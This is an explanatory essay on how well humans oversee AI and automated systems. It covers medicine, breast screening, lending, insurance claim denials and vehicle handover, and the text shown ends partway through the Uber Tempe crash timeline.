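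One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows both patterns. Each task used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI. They must have replaced at least 5% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

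Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), and somewhat better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task is probably real, but the gain in creative tasks could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

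These averages predict little about any particular hospital or bank, because results varied greatly between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance, and their average effect was positive but far too imprecise to rely on. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against the common arrangement of having a person approve or change each AI output, but it provides little evidence about the alternatives.

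### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

A radiologist may use the same software for years, but the typical participant in these experiments used an AI for one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found only ten in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along.

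Those ten supplied 98 of the 370 results. With such feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = +0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (g = +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This makes sense, because even a wrong explanation can sound convincing, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

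Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is tentative. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the ten papers may differ from the rest in other ways. Only 24 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations.

Learning can also stop people with AI from doing worse than the AI alone, without making them do better than it. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards the AI's answers when the AI did better than they did and they had the information to notice this. That can bring people up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, they have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

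Finding out whether a decision was right is easier in some jobs than others. A radiologist who recalls a woman after a mammogram can learn the biopsy result fairly soon, but a loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

### Clinical studies

Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found much the same as Vaccaro and colleagues. AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected, according to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*.

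Liu and colleagues also found that simultaneous review, in which clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, did better than sequential review. In studies of medical images, sequential review commonly means that the clinician judges first. If it means that here, the finding agrees with the heart-sound experiment, in which judging first brought no improvement.

The evidence is thinner for language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten qualifying studies in a search up to June 2025. Only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. The resulting interval ran from less than a tenth of unaided clinicians' accuracy to more than 30 times it, so the estimate is compatible with either a large loss or a large gain.

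#### Two mistakes in combining evidence

AI assistance brought no average gain to the 227 radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, although the AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, according to Ramesh and colleagues. Contextual information that the AI lacked did improve the radiologists' performance. They therefore had useful information to add to the AI's prediction but combined the two badly, which helps to explain the lack of gain.

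The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A hypothetical case shows how these two mistakes interact. A patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone looks at the image. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by six, raising the chance to 40%. The AI then flags the image, and that flag alone would also multiply the odds by six.

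If the AI has picked up something the radiologist missed, the odds rise sixfold again and the chance is 80%. If it has only reacted to the same shadow the radiologist saw, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 40%. A radiologist who makes both mistakes counts the flag as new evidence but only doubles the odds, and so arrives at 57% either way, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

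Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This supports deferral more strongly than the cost of review alone would.

Another option is to let a formula combine the answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI systems, because people and AI tended to make different errors. It seems fairly easy for the combination to outperform either alone when nobody has to decide how far to trust the AI. But pooling saves no work, because a person still has to diagnose every case independently. The study also used written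 cases instead of patients in a clinic.

#### From Tool to Teammate

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tried to improve how doctors and AI perform together by changing the conversation between them. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse a case, list where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise each suggestion. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians either to get the AI's opinion first or to answer alone before consulting it.

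The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Two other physicians graded their diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, then AI | 82% |
| AI, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for AI alone, which is close to the median.)

Both workflows clearly improved on the unaided physicians, though some of the second workflow's gain may have come from physicians reconsidering the cases, since the 75% is the average of the same physicians' first answers. Neither workflow showed complementarity. The difference between AI-first and AI alone was not statistically significant, but the figure for AI alone came from only 30 responses to six cases, so the trial can't show that the two were equal.

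The physicians who saw the AI's opinion first also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most to a patient. Among those who consulted the AI second, this part of the score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

One reason may be that the AI's answers followed the physician's, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases where the AI had been given the physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matching cases where it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from a language model should therefore have it answer before anyone enters the physician's view.

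### The argument for removing the physician

If AI is better than doctors and doctors make it worse, a hospital might protect patients by leaving the doctors out. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors made this case in *JAMA* in August 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI alone is, or soon will be, more accurate than physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
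2. When AI alone is more accurate, a physician who checks and corrects it lowers its accuracy.
3. Unsupervised AI would therefore give patients better and safer care in those tasks.

Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They exclude radiology because they think AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists. One of the four runs a company that provides AI-based care, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

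#### Is the AI more accurate with real patients?

There is good evidence that AI diagnoses written cases more accurately than doctors do. OpenAI's o3 model listed the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. Newer models have replaced o3, so the gap has probably grown. Some comparisons are unfair to doctors, however. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians in that test could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

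A written case also contains facts that somebody has already gathered and judged relevant. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine, describe chest pain as indigestion or leave before the examination is finished. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all the data behind the essay come from written or simulated cases, and that the exchange of information between a user and a model is a known point of failure.

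One of the better pieces of evidence is a 2023 randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Part of this large benefit may come from the AI being available every day, while patients wait weeks for an appointment. The result is weak evidence of whether the AI would be better at working out why a patient is losing weight.

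#### Does adding a physician make the AI worse?

The second premise rests largely on the figure of −0.54 from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. That figure is an average across many tasks, most of them outside medicine, and across participants who mostly had no chance to learn how good the AI was.

In the most striking medical example, the loss from adding a physician also depends on the workflow. In an earlier trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians using it as they liked scored 76%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, but with structured workflows, and the gap fell from 16 points to between 2 and 5. Their physicians had more experience with language models, which may explain some of the improvement.

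The premise will still probably become truer as AI improves and leaves physicians fewer errors to correct. Emanuel and colleagues add that highly trained experts are especially likely to reject an algorithm's advice, and that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it.

#### Does higher accuracy make care safer?

The argument is weakest where it moves from accuracy to safety. The experiments used a fixed AI on a fixed set of cases, so they can't show what happens under drift. The second premise implies that a physician who lowers the accuracy of a good AI may raise the accuracy of a failing one, as happened in the heart-sound experiment once the AI was always wrong.

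A hospital could monitor the AI's performance instead of involving a physician in each decision, and monitoring is better at detecting a gradual decline. But monitoring requires correct answers to compare the AI's with, and for most diagnoses physicians have to establish them by assessing some of the patients independently. A hospital whose physicians no longer diagnosed such patients would have trouble finding anyone to do that.

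Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. If an AI made no dangerous mistakes in 377 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or 8,000 in a million patients. A single fault can also affect every hospital that uses the same model, while one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. These risks are a good reason for caution, but they support physician review only if physicians catch the dangerous mistakes. The doctors who reviewed drafted replies to patients missed most of the dangerous mistakes in the drafts.

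Some medical decisions depend on what the patient wants. An 85-year-old with a slow-growing cancer may reasonably refuse an operation that a scoring guide counts as correct. Patients may also want a person to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. These are good reasons to keep physicians involved in care, but weaker reasons to have them second-guess each diagnosis. A physician could discuss the options with the patient without changing the AI's reading of the scan.

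The argument is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks with quick, measurable results, such as adjusting insulin within set limits. To support it for diagnosis in general, researchers need trials that compare unsupervised and supervised AI in real patients and measure serious harm as well as accuracy.

### Reassigning radiologists in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a less drastic change. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although few of the women screened have cancer. The trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

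In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists turned on after first looking at the mammogram without them. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

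The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score first, even though this might seem to invite automation bias. They wanted them to be more alert where cancer was likely and slower to raise a false alarm where it wasn't.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

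| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Few oversight designs have such good evidence. None of the other studies here combines random assignment, this many real patients and two years of follow-up.

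The result for interval cancers is less certain. The difference between 82 cases with AI support and 93 without could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

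AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early may help the women. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is fairly reassuring. But finding extra harmless cancers would also raise the measured sensitivity, so the AI-supported group's 80.5% may overstate how well the screening worked.

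Radiologists may have got better at using the AI during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists detected 20% more cancers in the AI-supported group than in the control group. Subtracting those figures from the final ones gives about 57% more among the remaining 26,000. The increase could be due to chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to trust the AI as they saw the results for women they had recalled. Berger and colleagues found that most experiments lacked this kind of feedback.

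MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't establish complementarity. Its results do suggest that the radiologists spared many women unnecessary tests. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whom the AI put at extra-high risk. Recalling them all would have sent about 400 more women for further tests, and many of them presumably had no cancer.

Radiologists also found cancers that the AI had rated less suspicious. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in MASAI, between 34 and 44 of the 338 cancers were in women with lower scores, and radiologists would not have found them by reading only the high-risk mammograms. Finding them took almost 49,000 readings, or more than 1,100 for each cancer. In the high-risk group, where two radiologists read each mammogram,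 they found a cancer about every 25 readings.

The contrast explains the appeal of software like Vara's, which clears the least suspicious mammograms without any radiologist. MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram, so its good results don't show that screening without one is safe. When software faults prevented the AI from analysing 342 mammograms, those women got the standard double reading. A clinic that had dismissed its second readers would have found that harder to do.

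## Human review in lending and insurance decisions

Loan officers who wrongly refuse an applicant get none of the feedback that may have helped the Swedish radiologists, because the applicant has no chance to repay. Lawmakers also expect people who review financial decisions to prevent unfair treatment, such as refusing a woman a loan that a man with the same finances would get.

### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

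In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers do this. Their experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (HR).

First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and could return any amount. They returned 108 points on average.

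The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

Finally, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers chose whom to lend to, the HR staff chose whom to hire, and better choices earned them more money. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its grades for both applicants, and the researchers told them whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

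| Average repayment to the bankers, in points | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| From the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The bankers did about as well as random choice would have, with or without AI. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, whichever AI they had. Choosing at random would give 50%, and following the AI in one case out of ten while choosing at random in the rest would give 55%.

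The AI still influenced who got chosen. Without it, participants as a whole favoured women and Germans, although the bankers among them showed no clear bias by gender or nationality. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but German participants still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, participants chose fewer Italians, but the effect on gender bias is less clear. The project's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), describes a switch to discrimination against women, while the full report finds that switch mainly among male participants.

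Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose more of them, and this link was about equally strong with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Despite the warning, participants rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but participants largely ignored both AIs, so it is a weak test of automation bias, which is the problem at a bank whose officers accept nearly every score.

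The task also gave the professionals little chance to be useful, because they couldn't question an applicant, ask for a document or learn how their earlier choices had turned out. Keeping a few euros in a game is a poor proxy for defaulting on a loan. The "fair" AI ignored gender but still used income, which may differ between men and women, so it didn't guarantee equal treatment.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Bank officers may not raise fairness themselves, so a bank that wants fair decisions has to write fairness into its override rules and check the results.

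### The facts a credit model lacks

Loan officers, unlike the participants in the experiment, can gather more information. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the German research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system that banks commonly use. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow means that the result is ambiguous, in which case a risk analyst reviews the application and decides.

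One adviser told HIIG about a couple who wanted a mortgage while on parental leave. The adviser would never have thought the bank could offer them one, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and said to process the application manually. Parental leave lowers a family's income temporarily, and a rule based only on current income doesn't distinguish this from a lasting loss.

But under this form of deferral, a family whose income falls far enough may get a red light instead of a yellow one, and front-desk staff are not allowed to change a clear result. A bank could send analysts every refusal that follows a recent drop in income, whatever the colour of the light.

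HIIG found that most of these systems still use fixed rules and that some employees didn't know whether theirs used rules or AI. The study gives no figures on approvals or defaults. It shows that analysts can correct a bad refusal, but it doesn't measure how often they do so or how often they turn a good decision into a bad one.

### When loan officers overrule the AI

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses provides some numbers. Its AI recommends whether to approve each application and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them. (The share of all refusals that officers overturned is unknown, because privacy law bars the company from keeping data on rejected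 applicants.)

The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each under the officers' decisions, and Chen and colleagues estimate that they would have earned 12,109 yuan if the officers had followed the AI. The average gain from the officers' decisions was about 0.2% of the money lent, and their decisions reduced the profit on 43% of the loans. Much of the extra profit came from lending more, because officers approved credit lines 27% larger than the AI recommended.

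Even this small gain is uncertain, because nobody can observe the loans the AI would have made. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms, and that the company would have lent the money not given to refused applicants to other borrowers at its average interest rate. They could not test whether overrides changed the number of defaults, because the company nearly always recovered its money. To do so, it can contact borrowers' relatives and business associates to shame the borrowers into paying, so a profitable loan can still seriously harm the borrower.

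In the study, officers added more value when their notes recorded facts the AI lacked, such as a relative's willingness to help with repayments or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at the busiest times of day or around holidays. Home-town ties reduced profit by about 1% of the amount lent, nearly five times the average gain from discretion. Officers had not picked these borrowers, because the company assigned applications at random.

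In July 2024 the company began giving equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many of those loans defaulted when it evaluated them. Home-town ties then harmed officers' decisions less. But officers fell even further behind the AI on borrowers who also had loans elsewhere, perhaps because they trusted their own judgment in complicated cases that the AI handles better.

Some facts that make a loan safer are unfair to use. An applicant with prosperous children may well be more likely to repay, but a loan officer who considers this puts childless applicants at a disadvantage. Giving officers discretion can therefore improve a lender's predictions while making its decisions less fair.

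#### Experiments with real lenders

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared an algorithm with people in a randomised experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The algorithm and people did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The experiment is good evidence against leaving the whole decision to people, but it didn't test people who review an algorithm's recommendations.

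Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to review with a company that supplies AI credit scores to businesses that let customers pay later. Of 428 such businesses, a randomly chosen half got a slider for adjusting the credit limits the AI recommended. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other half's customers. But the improvement in credit risk came only from customers that were private companies with no public accounts and no social media, about which the AI presumably knew least. When several businesses were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but also won more sales.

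The most encouraging result comes from a field experiment in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), in which loan evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues showed no such advantage on average.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu attributes the gain to a small number of well-chosen overrides of an algorithm that was usually right. Evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons didn't make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them notice when those reasons contradicted each other, which was a good sign that the algorithm was wrong. The overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans.

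Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators did much better when they had both detailed information and explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. Explanations may have helped here, unlike in the meta-analysis, because evaluators could check them against the applicant's file.

#### Whom the overrides help

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier evidence that most of lenders' overrides of the model were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already at an advantage. A few lenders beat the model on both accuracy and fairness, but there was no known way to identify them in advance.

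Human overrides can reduce errors and still make lending decisions less fair. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 creditworthy applicants in each of two equally large groups. Loan officers overturn 40 of these refusals in the first group and 10 in the second. Wrongful refusals fall from 200 to 150, but people in the second group are now 50% more likely than those in the first to be wrongly refused. A test of the model alone would find no difference in wrongful refusals between the groups.

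Tasche (2012) notes in *Bounds for rating override rates* that most financial institutions monitor how often staff override ratings in their wholesale business, and typically take corrective action when the rate passes a set limit. Such a limit may restrain overconfident officers, but it doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. A bank also needs to compare approvals and defaults in each group before and after review.

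### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, a large American insurer, handled these reviews.

A Cigna system called PxDx checked whether the company considered the procedure on each claim justified for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described denying 50 at a time in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

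At that pace, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each file for three minutes would have taken 15,000.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple tool that matches codes, without AI, to speed up payment for common, low-cost procedures. The company added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

This reply is partly reasonable, since a computer can compare two codes without a doctor's help and 1.2 seconds is an average across batches. But it doesn't explain what the doctor contributed. A patient may have had a test for a good reason that the codes don't record. A doctor who never opens the file can't discover that reason, and the patient may have to pay the bill.

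Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue without deciding whether Cigna's denials were wrong.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The case against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the government's health coverage for older and disabled people.

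The lawsuit began in November 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the model to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements. They also allege that managers pressed staff to follow the model's predictions, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that runs naviHealth, denies that the model makes coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

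Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that the judge let some of the claims proceed in February 2025. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty to deal in good faith. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused in September 2025.

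On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over far more material. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, this includes all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict, records of the company's internal AI review board, and the names of the staff involved in denials for 300 patients. In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff treats the order as a sign that such cases are gaining traction.

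The company must also produce performance reviews and pay records for its care coordinators and medical directors. These records could show whether reviewers were free to disagree with the model or were penalized for it, like the hypothetical loan officer Chloe.

The plaintiffs want to represent patients nationwide, but the court must first certify them as a class. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on certification. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a "filed-rate" defence against the plaintiffs' claim for part of their premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). That defence would bar challenges to prices that a regulator has accepted. None of these rulings decides whether nH Predict determined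 the denials or whether the denials were wrong.

### Why winning appeals are a poor measure of errors

The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed nH Predict denials are reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and about 1.8 reversals. News reports often describe the reversal rate as a 90% error rate for nH Predict, but it provides almost no information about the other 998 denials.

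Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers illustrate the problem on a larger scale. The health policy organisation KFF reported in 2025 that these insurers had fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those:

| | Per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 96 |
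| Appealed and upheld | 21 |
| Never appealed | 883 |

At most 9.6% of all denials were wrong if every denial that nobody appealed was right, but the figure could be as high as 97.9% if all the unappealed denials were wrong. The reversal rate of 81.7% can't narrow this range, because people don't choose at random whether to appeal. A doctor is more likely to help with an appeal when the case is strong, which makes appealed denials more likely than average to be wrong. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

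A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have left a test result out of the original request and sent it with the appeal. In that case the denial was reasonable on the evidence the reviewer had, although the patient still lost time.

A random sample of denials is not skewed by who appeals. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of about 250 such denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers, all from one week in June 2019. Its experts concluded that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rate on appeal, but if 13% also applied in 2023, that year's 3.2 million denials would include about 416,000 requests that should have been approved.

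### Laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

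The law's wording addresses most of the concerns about Cigna. It covers simple software as well as AI, and includes reviews after treatment. A doctor who denies 50 claims in ten seconds can't have considered each patient's medical history. But the law sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator would need the insurer's logs to detect a doctor who opens each file and barely reads it. Insurers may still automate approvals, which is sensible because a quick approval rarely harms the patient.

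SB 1120 would not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth case, even in California, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has required these insurers to base decisions on the individual patient. CMS has said that a predicted length of stay alone can't justify ending a patient's care. Federal law also limits what states can require of employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly.

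In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself. Technology companies in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. The software can support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to deny. If a doctor doesn't seek approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

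CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. If a company's share were 10%, denying a $20,000 implant would earn it $2,000. The clinician who decides works for that company, so requiring a clinician to decide doesn't remove the financial pressure to deny. The quality adjustment could offset some of that pressure, but only if it detects wrongful denials.

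Spending on these treatments could fall because the companies reject unnecessary requests, because they reject necessary ones, or because doctors stop asking, so savings alone can't show which is happening. CMS could estimate the harm from wrongful denials by having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials, as the inspector general did, and by following patients whose doctors no longer request the treatment.

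## Taking over in time in vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants

The driver of a self-steering car may have only a few seconds to correct it, whereas a patient can appeal against a denied treatment weeks later. In a handover, a person takes charge when the automation fails or reaches its limits. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and do it.

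At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a driver who needs five seconds for these steps travels 150 metres in that time. If the driver then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs another 56 metres to stop.

Alarms mainly shorten the first step, noticing. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe transfer of control requires situational awareness, meaning that the person already knows what is going on. If noticing takes one of the five seconds and understanding takes two, an instant alarm saves at most 30 metres, and a driver who has been watching the road can save up to 60 more.

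### Bainbridge's "ironies"

The classic account of why handover goes wrong is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns chemical plants and power stations. Bainbridge argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

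Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that after years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of running plants by hand, which the automated plants of the time relied on.

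Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't get that time to prepare.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

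Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If it develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators can practise on simulators or run the process by hand for part of each shift. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

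Automation can make a system safer overall even if drivers lose practice. Suppose drivers in full practice handle 99.8% of hazards, so 100,000 hazards lead to 200 crashes. An automated system handles 99.9% and leaves 100 to drivers who are out of practice and fail half the time, so there are 50 crashes instead of 200. But a company that counted on its drivers to handle nearly all of those 100 hazards would have badly underestimated the risk.

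### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber made this mistake with the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling through Tempe at night at about 72 km/h, and the pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road.

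| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
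| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
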